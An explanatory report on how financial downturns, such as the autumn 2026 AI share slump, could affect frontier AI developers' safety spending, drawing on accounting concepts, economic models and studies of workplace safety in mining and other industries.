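# How financial downturns affect safety budgets at frontier AI developers

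## What is a safety budget, and what does a downturn do to a company's cash?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety budget is what it spends on staff, computing power and outside services to find out how its models could cause harm and to make that harm less likely. The budget comes out of the same cash as the company's other spending, so it depends on what customers pay and on how much more investors are willing to put in.

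Whether developers cut safety work when money runs short became a practical question in autumn 2026. AI-linked shares began to fall soon after the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite reached a record on October 6. By November 25, the narrower Nasdaq-100 had briefly dropped 20% below its October high, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

### What the money buys

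A safety budget pays for:

- alignment research, the attempt to make a model reliably pursue what its developers intend and to detect when it does not
- tests for dangerous capabilities, for instance whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network
- safeguards on models in use, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filters that catch the requests it misses, and staff who look for misuse
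- security, which covers both the containment of models under test and the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run)
- outside evaluators, so that somebody other than the developer's own staff examines the model
- computing power for all of this; safety researchers need the same chips as the product teams, and an hour that a test takes up is an hour the company cannot sell.

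People disagree about what counts as safety spending, because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Training a model to follow instructions closely reduces accidents and makes customers happier. Good security protects the model's weights from both criminals and competitors.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability in one part of the field, the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers use to score safety. They took the results of a few dozen language models on ordinary capability tests, including mathematics and medical exam questions, and extracted a single factor that explained roughly 70% of the variation between models, which they used as a general capability score. They then checked how closely a ranking of the models by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, on a scale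 where 100% means the same order and zero means no relation.

Among chat models, scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general capability. Ordinary capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore expect to improve its alignment scores just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing", and they would reserve the term "safety research" for work on goals that can be measurably separated from general capability.

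Many alignment researchers would count more work as safety, and Ren and colleagues present the argument for doing so. A model's abilities may carry over to new situations while its goals do not, in which case alignment needs separate work even if current benchmark scores closely track capability. The study covers models from 2024 or earlier and analyzes benchmarks rather than budgets, so it can't show what share of a developer's safety spending is really product spending. It does give a reason to be wary of a company's own total for safety spending, because in a bad year the company could keep that total level by relabeling product work as safety.

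### Profit, loss and cash

Company accounts measure profit and cash separately, and a company can pay salaries only with cash. *What is an income statement?*, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explains profit using a made-up small business with revenue of $835,000. Subtracting $250,000 for the direct cost of what it sold and $210,000 for overheads leaves $375,000 in operating profit, the result of running the business. Interest of $7,000 and tax of $77,000 reduce this to a net income of $291,000. When costs exceed revenue, the same two lines show an operating loss and a net loss. The statement has no line for safety. The pay of safety staff and the cost of their computing power are running costs, so they reduce operating profit.

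Neither line shows how much money moved. A company that pays for a data centre today records the expense over many years, as depreciation. According to the SEC's guide to the cash flow statement, accountants get from net income to cash by adjusting for non-cash items such as depreciation. The statement also includes equipment purchases and money raised by selling new shares or taking out long-term loans. A company can therefore run out of cash while it builds, even if it is profitable. It can also end the year with more cash than it started with despite an enormous net loss.

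Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case of the gap between reported losses and cash flow. For the first half of 2026 it reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7bn, of which $72.4bn was a non-cash charge, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The main reason was convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explains that the notes gained value as Anthropic's valuation soared, and because they were a debt, Anthropic had to book the increase as a loss. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9bn. Someone judging from the net loss would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic could not afford its safety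 staff.

### Burn, runway and run rate

Cash burn is the amount by which the cash a company pays out exceeds the cash it takes in over some period. Published definitions vary a little. The SEC (2024), in a glossary for small companies, has only the rate at which a company spends its cash, while the Angel Capital Association's *Angel Guidebook Glossary of Terms* specifies net cash. The net version is the one that matters for survival. Runway is how long the company's cash lasts at its present rate of burn:

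runway in months = 12 × cash ÷ (yearly payments − yearly receipts)

A hypothetical developer has $40bn in cash, receives $50bn a year and pays out $70bn. It burns $20bn a year, so its cash lasts 24 months. If its receipts fall by a fifth, to $40bn, and its payments stay the same, it burns $30bn a year and its cash lasts 16 months.

A 20% fall in receipts has raised the burn by half and shortened the runway by a third. Burn is the difference between payments and receipts, which are both much larger, so a modest percentage change in either changes the burn by a large percentage. To restore a 24-month runway, the company would have to cut its payments by $10bn, or one-seventh. But suppose $50bn of the $70bn goes on non-cancellable commitments, which are contracts, usually for computing power, that the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It would then have to take the whole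 $10bn from the other $20bn, which covers salaries among other things, and so cut that spending by half.

Runway is only a projection, which assumes that receipts and payments hold steady and no new funding arrives. A company whose receipts match its payments has unlimited runway. Managers have good reason to act long before the last month, because investors can dictate terms to a company that is about to run out of cash.

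Outsiders estimating a developer's receipts often have only its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds its monthly subscriptions times 12. Ghosh points out in *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* that a run rate extrapolates from current performance and does not measure what a company earned over a year. If sales have begun to shrink, a run rate from the last good month overstates future revenue.

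Runway estimates also depend on how a company counts revenue. OpenAI indicated to investors that its annualised revenue for September 2026 was approaching $70bn, but at a separate event gave them a figure of almost $50bn. Reuters, in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), cited a person familiar with the matter who said the gap came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI does not. If the runway calculation for the invented developer above used $70bn instead of $50bn, it would show the company burning no cash.

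### Three kinds of downturn

People use "downturn" for at least three situations, and they strain a company's cash in different ways.

Customers may buy less in a downturn. Receipts then drop, as in the invented example, and the burn rises as soon as the payments stop. Developers have little contractual protection against this if their customers resemble Anthropic's. Muppidi and Hirsch write that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

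Capital can become scarce or expensive while customers keep buying as before. The company's burn does not change at first, but its chance of raising more money before its runway ends falls. This happened a good deal in the autumn of 2026. CNA reported a yield of almost 18% on the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing capacity for AI, which is roughly the rate new lenders would demand. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX or Google's parent Alphabet hit record levels, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. It was a bad time for credit to tighten, because AI spending had outrun operating cash that year at most of the giant US cloud companies and debt was increasingly filling the gap, according to a European Central Bank finding cited in *The AI crash is what the revolution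 needs* (Croucher, 2026).

A company faces a financing constraint when it cannot raise money cheaply enough to fund spending that would be worth its cost. A project that returns 10% a year is worth funding with a loan at 6%. If lenders want 18%, the company drops the project, even though it would still return 10%. But an expensive loan does not prove that a constraint exists, because lenders may have correctly judged the company's plans to be poor.

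The remaining possibility is that one company does badly while the rest do well. In early December 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's revenue growth had stalled since the end of September. The company had ended November with a run rate of $50bn, about 20% below its internal target, and the newspaper attributed much of the shortfall to a slow launch for the GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI replied, in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That doesn't rule out the reported stall, which began after the quarter ended.

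NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* rightly cautioned that figures from one company do not establish a collapse in demand for AI. Investors sold anyway, and shares in the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell around 8% that morning. One developer's bad quarter can therefore make it more expensive for other developers to raise money, even when their own sales are fine. Whether the trouble is limited to one company still matters for safety work, because researchers who lose their jobs there may find a rival ready to hire them. That is much less likely when every developer is short of money at once.

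### Why a falling share price matters to a company that loses no cash by it

None of these falls took cash from the companies. Once a company has sold its shares, investors trade them with one another on what the SEC calls a secondary market, and the company takes no part in those sales. Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 on November 25, 11% below the price in its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) the week before, but Anthropic kept the money it had raised at the higher price. Even in an IPO, a company receives cash only for the shares it sells itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company would receive nothing from the shares that existing holders sold.

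If a company's valuation falls, it must give up a larger stake to raise the same sum in its next round of funding. The valuation is what the company and its investors agree it is worth. Suppose the invented developer wants $20bn to cover another year of burn. If investors value it at $400bn, including the new money, they receive 5% of the company. At $200bn they receive 10%, and the existing shareholders' portion shrinks accordingly, which is called dilution.

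For the largest developers, the amount investors will provide may matter more than the share of the company they want in return. OpenAI first sought $30bn or more at a valuation of $1.4tn, but by December, according to Business Standard, it was seeking $20bn at $1.25tn. The lower valuation would raise the cost of each $10bn only from about 0.7% of the company to about 0.8%, but the round would bring in at least $10bn less. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that the calendar of share offerings was thinning that October as choppy markets led other companies to delay.

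A low share price can also reduce a company's cash through its payroll. The SEC notes that companies pay staff partly in shares to save cash, among other reasons. When the shares lose value, the staff have in effect taken a pay cut. The company can give them more shares, which dilutes other shareholders, or make up the difference in cash, which shortens its runway. If it does neither, some of them will leave, and the company may lose safety researchers without deciding to cut the safety budget.

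## Why might a shortage of cash lead a developer to cut safety work, and why might it not?

A company that treats safety as an investment keeps adding to it for as long as the next dollar saves more than it costs. That cost is higher than a dollar if cash is scarce, or if the same staff and chips could be making something to sell. The company stops at the point where

d × L = 1 + c + p

- L is the loss the company expects to avoid because of the last dollar it spends on safety.
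- d turns that saving, which comes later, into today's money. At 10% interest a dollar three years away is worth $0.75 now, so d is 0.75.
- 1 is the dollar itself.
- c is the extra value of a dollar when cash is scarce. If raising another dollar would cost the company's owners $1.30, c is 0.30. A company that can borrow freely at a normal rate has a c of zero.
- p is the profit, over and above their cost, that the people and machines behind that dollar would earn on other work.

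Suppose the last dollar spent on safety avoids a loss of $2 three years from now, so d × L is $1.50. In good times c is zero and p is 0.50, so the right-hand side, 1 + c + p, is also 1.50. If a downturn raises c to 0.40 and lowers p to 0.20, the right-hand side rises to 1.60, and the company cuts safety spending. But if c rises only to 0.20 and p falls to 0.10, the right-hand side falls to 1.30, and the company should spend more on safety than it did in the boom.

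In the formula, c is the cash effect, the pressure to spend less on safety when cash is short. The opportunity-cost effect, p, is the pressure to spend less on safety in good times, because the same people and machines could instead produce more to sell. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) write in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that theory does not settle which effect is stronger, and their data from US metal mines show both.

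The effect depends on the kind of downturn. When customers buy less, c rises and p falls, so the outcome depends on how much each changes. When only capital becomes scarce, c rises and p stays the same, since the chips can still earn as much as before, and the formula predicts a cut. Investors can turn against a company even when its business is doing well. Business Standard reported that shares in the server maker Dell fell 7.2% on November 25, 2026, although the company had just raised its forecasts for the third time that year.

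A drop in demand can leave a developer with idle chips. If it can't cancel its contracts for those chips, running a safety test on them adds little expense beyond the researchers' salaries, which it still has to pay in cash.

### Why the cash effect might win

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out that safety spending may be especially vulnerable to financing constraints because it pays off slowly. Serious accidents are also rare, so managers struggle to show investors what the money bought. This problem is worse for AI developers, because the catastrophes that much alignment research aims to prevent have never happened, and nobody can count how many a team has averted.

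The owners collect the benefit only if the company survives. If it has a 70% chance of lasting three years, the $1.50 in the example is worth $1.05 to them.

L also leaves out harm to other people unless the company ends up paying for it. A factory pays for some of that harm because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs, as Cohn and Wardlaw note. By contrast, a hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model may never have dealt with the model's developer. Rival developers also leave out harm to each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several developers competing for one commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and none counts losses to the public.

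Debt makes a developer near failure more likely to cut safety work. If a developer with assets worth $40bn and debts of $50bn closed today, its lenders would take everything. Safety work that preserved another $5bn of assets would benefit only the lenders, so the shareholders have no reason to pay for it.

Shareholders may even want to take more risk. Suppose the same developer can rush out a model without finishing its tests, with a 40% chance that its assets double to $80bn and a 60% chance of an accident that wipes them out. The gamble loses $8bn on average, but the shareholders still gain from it. If it succeeds, they keep the $30bn that remains after the debts. If it fails, they lose nothing, because the debts already exceeded the assets. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this temptation in 1976. Lenders know about it and can write conditions into their loans,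 and it is weak at a developer that has raised most of its money by selling shares.

Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, study what debt does to a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. Good quality costs money now and earns it back through later sales. In certain situations, they show, debt makes a firm's promise of quality less credible. The opposite can hold for firms whose assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. A developer that owns its chips may be closer to that case than one that rents them, though chips would fetch much less if several developers were selling at once. Among airlines, service got worse in financial distress but was better in bankruptcy than in distress, according to Phillips and Sertsios, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*

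Even without debt, a company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In his model, when the law makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, those with more assets take more care, and those with few enough assets take none.

A fall in a developer's share price can weaken its incentive to be careful, because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a $10m test programme lowers the chance of a $500bn accident from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. It prevents $50m of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But if the developer is worth $400bn, the programme is worth only $40m to its owners. If the valuation halves to $200bn, the programme is worth $20m to them, and below $100bn it is worth less than it costs.

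*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes liability rules for AI developers, accepts that a company's solvency limits what it will pay in practice. Shavell (2005) argues that people with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause engage in harmful activities too often. His model concerns individuals, and he expects many but not all of its conclusions to apply to firms.

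This argument probably applied little to the largest developers in late 2026. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25tn that December, so an accident would have had to do more than a trillion dollars of damage before the limit on its assets mattered. The argument is stronger for a smaller developer, or for a large one after a much deeper crash.

### How much time the savings would buy

The invented developer, after its sales fell, had $40bn in cash, received $40bn a year and paid out $70bn. Its runway was 16 months. Give it a safety budget of $0.7bn, or 1% of its payments. If it ended all its safety work, it would burn $29.3bn a year instead of $30bn:

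12 × 40 ÷ 29.3 = 16.4 months

Closing every safety team would extend the developer's runway by less than two weeks. The developer needs to save $10bn a year to get back to a 24-month runway, and the closures would provide 7% of that.

The 1% share is an assumption, as is the 5% of a developer's computing power that goes to safety research in Gan's model. If safety took 5% of the invented developer's payments, ending safety work would add about two months.

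So a manager looking for the cheapest way to keep the developer in business would not start with the safety teams. But managers often cut every department by the same percentage. To restore its runway, the developer had to halve the spending it was free to cut. Spreading that cut evenly would halve the safety budget, even if no one had decided that safety was a poor use of money.

The calculation also leaves out the revenue the company could earn by selling the computing capacity that safety work uses. *AI放緩誰先遭殃？*, an article by 張 on the site of Taiwan's United Daily News, cites a Bloomberg analysis that found stricter safety checks need a great deal of computing power to probe models for hidden flaws, train them further and monitor them around the clock. If half of the $0.7bn is computing power under a non-cancellable contract, ending safety work saves only $0.35bn, which buys the developer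 less than six days. If customers would pay $1.5bn a year for the freed capacity, however, the developer gains about a month. Those customers exist in a funding squeeze, but probably not in a slump in demand.

Delaying a release can cost more than either. If a model would bring in an extra $1bn a month and testing delays it by a month, skipping the tests gives the developer an extra $1bn. At the rate it burns cash, that would last 12 days, about as long as it would gain by permanently ending the safety budget. A developer desperate for cash therefore has more reason to shorten the tests before a big release than to lay off the testers.

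Slowing down may also make capital more expensive. The Philadelphia index of chip makers fell 5.1% on September 14, 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). But investors were reacting to a possible slowdown of the entire industry, and OpenAI had also ruled out an IPO that year, so the fall does not show how they would treat one developer that delayed one model.

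### Why a developer might keep paying

Safety researchers who know a company's own models are hard to replace. Laying them off saves their salaries at once, but the company must recruit and train new people when conditions improve, so it has little reason to lay them off in a short downturn. Avoiding that later recruitment and training is no reason to keep them if the company doubts it will last the year.

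A developer short of cash might also keep funding safety work to reassure business customers. They have to trust a supplier with their data and build its model into their own work, and they may ask for evidence of testing and security before they sign. Arping and Lóránth note in *Corporate Leverage and Product Differentiation Strategy* that customers become reluctant to deal with financially fragile firms, so a developer in visible trouble has particular reason not to worry them further. This protects work that customers care about, such as security and reliability, much more than research into whether a future model might deceive its developers.

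The law can strengthen the incentive too. It may require some safety work outright, and it may also excuse a company from liability if it took proper care. Economists call the second approach a negligence rule, and Shavell shows that it preserves the incentive at much lower levels of wealth than a rule that makes the company pay for every accident. Suppose a developer is worth $50bn. If it must pay for every accident, the $10m test programme reduces its expected liability by only $5m, so it skips the tests. Under a negligence rule, running the tests frees it from liability altogether. If it skips them, it faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50bn, an expected cost of $50m, so it pays for the tests. It would keep doing so until its value fell to about $10bn. The negligence rule works only if a court can tell what proper care would have been.

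A company with few assets might even spend too much on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, recounts the economist Beard's point that such a company is partly spending other people's money, because some of it might otherwise have gone to the victims of an accident. This effect is tiny if only an accident can ruin the developer, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin makes each dollar of safety spending only a tenth of a cent cheaper. It grows if the company is likely to fail for ordinary business reasons. With a 30% chance of failure, a dollar left in the bank is worth only 70 cents to the owners, which offsets the earlier argument that they may not be around to benefit from safety work. The remaining reason to cut that work is that the unspent dollar might keep the company in business, but that chance was small in the runway example.

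Finally, a downturn that hits every developer may relieve the pressure to release early. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. If the rivals are also short of money, a company loses less by waiting. The race was intense while money was plentiful. In September 2026, before AI shares fell, industry insiders told Mills (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026) that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

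### Would a crash make AI safer?

Some people who worry about AI see a crash as an opportunity. The essay *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* argues for campaigning early in a period of industry weakness, rather than waiting until the industry has AI that can act autonomously. The economist Raghuram Rajan argues in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* that if computing power becomes scarcer, investors will have to limit how much of it goes into developing new models, and regulation can catch up. He was writing about political limits on data centres, but a lack of money to build them would have a similar effect on the supply of chips.

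Estimates of how long a crash would delay AI development vary with the assumptions. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, thought that a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his own forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three developers are racing. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research extends it only to 22.1 months, because the model assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. A crash could stop that growth. Setting the growth to zero in Gan's equations, with the research share unchanged, gives about 32 months. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario rather than estimates, so the comparison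 is more useful than the number of months. It suggests that having fewer new chips would slow development more than a modest shift of existing chips away from research.

Extra time makes AI safer only if safety research continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate, so any delay helps safety catch up. But if the crash also shuts down safety teams, the threshold may rise more slowly. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, so the same year without any would cut the danger only to about 60%.

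Companies in financial trouble may speed up rather than slow down, which would undermine the hope that a downturn calms the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

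That finding is tentative. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, and they found the effect of race position in a later, exploratory analysis, where its statistical significance depended on which variables they included. The evidence was more robust that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Nobody in the experiment was running out of money, so it tests the fear of losing a race rather than the fear of bankruptcy.

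Still, a developer short of cash that rushed out a dangerous model could lead a competitor with no cash problem to loosen its safety rules. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

A crash might also leave fewer developers. In Gan's main case, each developer races harder the more rivals it has, so closures would ease the pressure to race. But the survivors could become more powerful. A commenter on the essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects companies such as Google to acquire whichever of the failed firms' researchers and nearly finished data centres they want. The failures might also be mostly American. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash could accelerate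 China's rise, in which case the surviving US developers would still have Chinese rivals to race against.

Money for safety work outside the companies would probably shrink at the same time. Todd warned that many donors to this work hold wealth tied to AI shares and could lose half their capital in a crash. He also expected AI policy to lose some of its urgency for several years, because people who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists. Charities and research groups might then be unable to hire the safety researchers whom developers had let go.

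## Do companies in other industries cut safety when money is short?

Companies in other industries usually cut safety by a modest amount when a shortage of cash is the only change. But a slump in sales also takes away the pressure to produce, and in US metal mines, falling prices made work safer on balance.

Researchers can rarely observe safety cuts directly. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies don't generally track their safety spending, much of which is staff time, such as training and supervision. But US employers have to log injuries, so most of these studies check whether injuries rise when money is short and, if they do, infer that the firm put less into safety.

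### When only the cash changes

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned those workplaces. The average workplace had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year. To avoid comparing a steelworks with an office, they mainly compared each of the 7,918 workplaces that appear in the records more than once with itself in other years.

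Injuries rose after firms took on debt. An increase in debt equal to 22% of a firm's assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, or slightly less than one extra injury at the average workplace. (The 22% is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much firms differ.) Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. A firm's cash balance and cash flow made no detectable difference in the same comparison.

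Debt and injuries could be correlated for reasons unrelated to safety budgets. Firms can borrow against heavy machinery, and people get hurt on it. Bad management may lead to both debt and injuries. Injuries also cost money, so they might cause the debt. But then injuries should have predicted later borrowing, and they did not.

To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed how much cash some firms had and left other firms alone:

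- In 2004 a temporary US tax break let firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which was a windfall for firms that had such profits.
- The credit crunch that began in August 2007 made it hard to replace loans as they came due. Firms that owed a lot within the next year in effect lost cash.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s in 2009. Oil producers had more cash to spend on their other businesses when oil was expensive, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at injuries in those other businesses.

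For each event they paired every affected workplace with a similar one at an unaffected firm, and compared how the two injury rates changed.

| Event | Effect on the firm's cash | Change in injuries per million hours worked (average 24.7) | Estimated effect of a cash shock of standard size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break | More cash | 0.6 fewer | 8.7% fewer injuries |
| Credit crunch | Less cash | 0.7 more | 11.9% more injuries |
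| Oil price | More cash when oil rises | 0.8 fewer for each 2.7-fold rise in the price | 8.4% fewer injuries |

The changes in injuries per million hours are small, at 2% to 3% of the average rate. The percentages in the last column are larger because they show each result scaled up to a change in cash flow worth 14.6% of a firm's assets. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that the tax break and the credit crunch were each worth only about 4% of assets, and they advise caution about the scaled figures.

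Of the three events, the credit crunch most resembles a downturn, but it provided the weakest test. Consumer businesses made up 59% of the affected workplaces but only 21% of the comparison group, and injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before the crunch. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the test 12 times, matching the groups on a different characteristic each time. Injuries rose more at the affected workplaces in every version, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one. The oil test had a different weakness, because it relied on 150 workplaces belonging to just 19 firms. Still, the three events affected largely different firms, so a hidden flaw would have to produce the same pattern in all three tests.

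Two details matter for AI developers. First, the estimates for the tax break, taken at face value, imply that it reduced injuries only at firms whose debts exceeded about a tenth of their assets. Firms with little debt could presumably already afford the safety work they wanted. Second, the credit crunch had no detectable effect on injuries that kept people off work. These injuries are less common, so a real effect would have been harder to detect, and effects on even rarer accidents would be much harder to detect.

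### When the price of the product changes too

Workplaces are not safest in a boom, so money can't be the only thing that affects safety. Charles and colleagues cite several studies of the whole economy in which injury rates rose in good times, as well as studies of individual firms in which more profitable firms were safer. They set out to explain how both findings could be true.

Charles and colleagues studied US metal mines, which must report their injuries and working hours to the government every quarter. World markets set the prices of these metals, and US mines are too small to influence them. The United States produces less than a tenth of the world's supply of every metal in the study except molybdenum. A jump in the price of a mine's metal is therefore a matter of luck, not management. The researchers collected prices for 16 mined commodities from 1983 to 2015 and compared each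 mine's injuries with those of a year earlier.

A 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal raised the hours worked there by 0.33% in the next quarter. It also raised injuries per full-time worker by 0.15%, so the extra hours alone do not explain the increase in injuries. Routine government inspections found 0.13% more breaches of safety rules. By the same estimates, a 20% fall in the price would reduce the injury rate by about 3%.

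Charles and colleagues tested the main other explanations for this pattern. Mines hire in booms, and new recruits have more accidents, but injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for over six months. Workers who fear for their jobs may hide minor injuries in a slump. Deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that led to days off are harder to hide, and as a group they also rose with the price. Future prices had no relation to current injuries, as one would expect if the price was the cause.

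Charles and colleagues then looked for changes in a mine's available cash that didn't come from changes in the value of its own output. Some mining companies own mines that produce different metals, and they can move money between them. When the price of silver rises, a gold mine whose parent company also owns a silver mine may get some of the extra cash, although its gold is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the average price of the metals from the company's other mines lowered a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. As a check, Charles and colleagues tried the price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce, and it had no effect.

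The two studies agree. Injuries fell after the tax break, which gave firms cash without making an hour of production more valuable. A higher gold price gave mines cash but also made each hour of digging worth more, and injuries rose. In the earlier formula, the higher price lowered *c* but raised *p* by more.

Although 0.15% is seven times 0.021%, the opportunity-cost effect may not be seven times as strong as the cash effect, because a mine receives only part of what its sister mines earn, and nobody measured how much. Injury rates at single-mine companies also hint at a cash effect. They rose by 0.074% for each 1% rise in the mine's own price, against 0.164% at companies with several mines. A single mine has no sister mines to draw on, so it was probably shorter of cash, and a higher price would have helped it pay for safety work it had put off. Both the 0.074% and the difference between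 the two groups fall just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

Evidence from mining may also overstate how dangerous booms are in other industries. High mineral prices make it profitable to dig in unstable ground that mines would otherwise leave alone. About 70% of the mines in the study produced gold.

### When a profit target is close

A company can feel short of money even when it has enough cash. Stock market analysts forecast listed companies' profits every quarter, and investors punish companies that miss the forecast. eBay's shares fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below the forecast.

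Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used data on 868 US firms from 2002 to 2011 to compare companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that only just reach a forecast have often strained to do so, for example by putting off spending. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they reported that the injury rate was roughly 12% higher at these companies than at the others.

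They found signs of two causes. Among companies that barely met their target, injuries were higher where they had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. Injuries were also higher where each employee produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or for longer.

The comparison group includes companies that missed their forecasts, which would tend to be in worse financial shape, yet the group as a whole had fewer injuries. A lack of money therefore can't be the whole explanation. Being close to a target also matters, because a small saving or a little extra output can decide whether the company reaches it. An AI developer with a release date or a funding round a few weeks away is in a similar position, even if it has plenty of cash.

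Caskey and Ozel could not use an outside change in company finances, like the tax break or the metal prices. Companies that just reach their forecasts may therefore differ from others in ways that also affect injuries, such as having more aggressive managers. However, *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) cites a 2005 survey in which a large proportion of managers said that they cut maintenance and staff training to meet earnings targets.

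The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with a lot of government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. In all three settings, someone makes the company face the consequences of an injury soon after it happens.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more stock market analysts follow. Managers of those firms are also more likely to discuss safety when they present results. Pressure to meet analysts' forecasts might lead a company to cut corners on safety, but the analysts' attention might also make it harder to do so unnoticed.

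### When lenders gain control

Loan contracts often require the borrower to stay above some financial minimum, such as a certain net worth. If the borrower falls below it, even by a dollar, the lender can demand early repayment. Lenders seldom do this, and instead use the threat to get a higher interest rate, a smaller credit line or a say in how the company runs. About 40% of companies with debt break such a condition at some point, according to research that Chatterjee and colleagues cite, and most of them do not go bankrupt.

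A company just below the line is in nearly the same financial condition as one just above it, but its lenders have much more power. Chatterjee and colleagues based their test on this difference, using quarterly data on 2,049 US companies from 2000 to 2017. In the year after a breach, the number of what they call accidents rose by 22% and the penalties companies paid rose by 83%. They found the rise in accidents only at companies that had no credit rating or were very heavily in debt, and it was weaker where union membership was high.

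These figures look larger than Cohn and Wardlaw's, but they measure something else. The "accidents" are enforcement actions by the US workplace safety regulator, which can follow a severe injury, a worker's complaint or a targeted inspection. Another study that Chatterjee and colleagues cite found that companies cut about 10% of their jobs in the year after a breach. Workers who have just seen colleagues dismissed may be more willing to complain, so enforcement actions could rise without any more injuries.

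If the result holds, lenders can cause safety cuts without having any view about safety. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a lender who knows little about a business may demand lower overall costs and let the managers choose what to cut. The managers then have a strong reason to cut spending that nobody will miss before the next payment is due.

### Airlines, railways, trucks and nuclear plants

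Older research looked mostly at transport, because people worried that deregulation would lead struggling carriers to skimp on maintenance. The results conflict. Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, review them:

- Railways: in data from the 1960s, Golbe found signs that companies in financial difficulty had weaker safety records.
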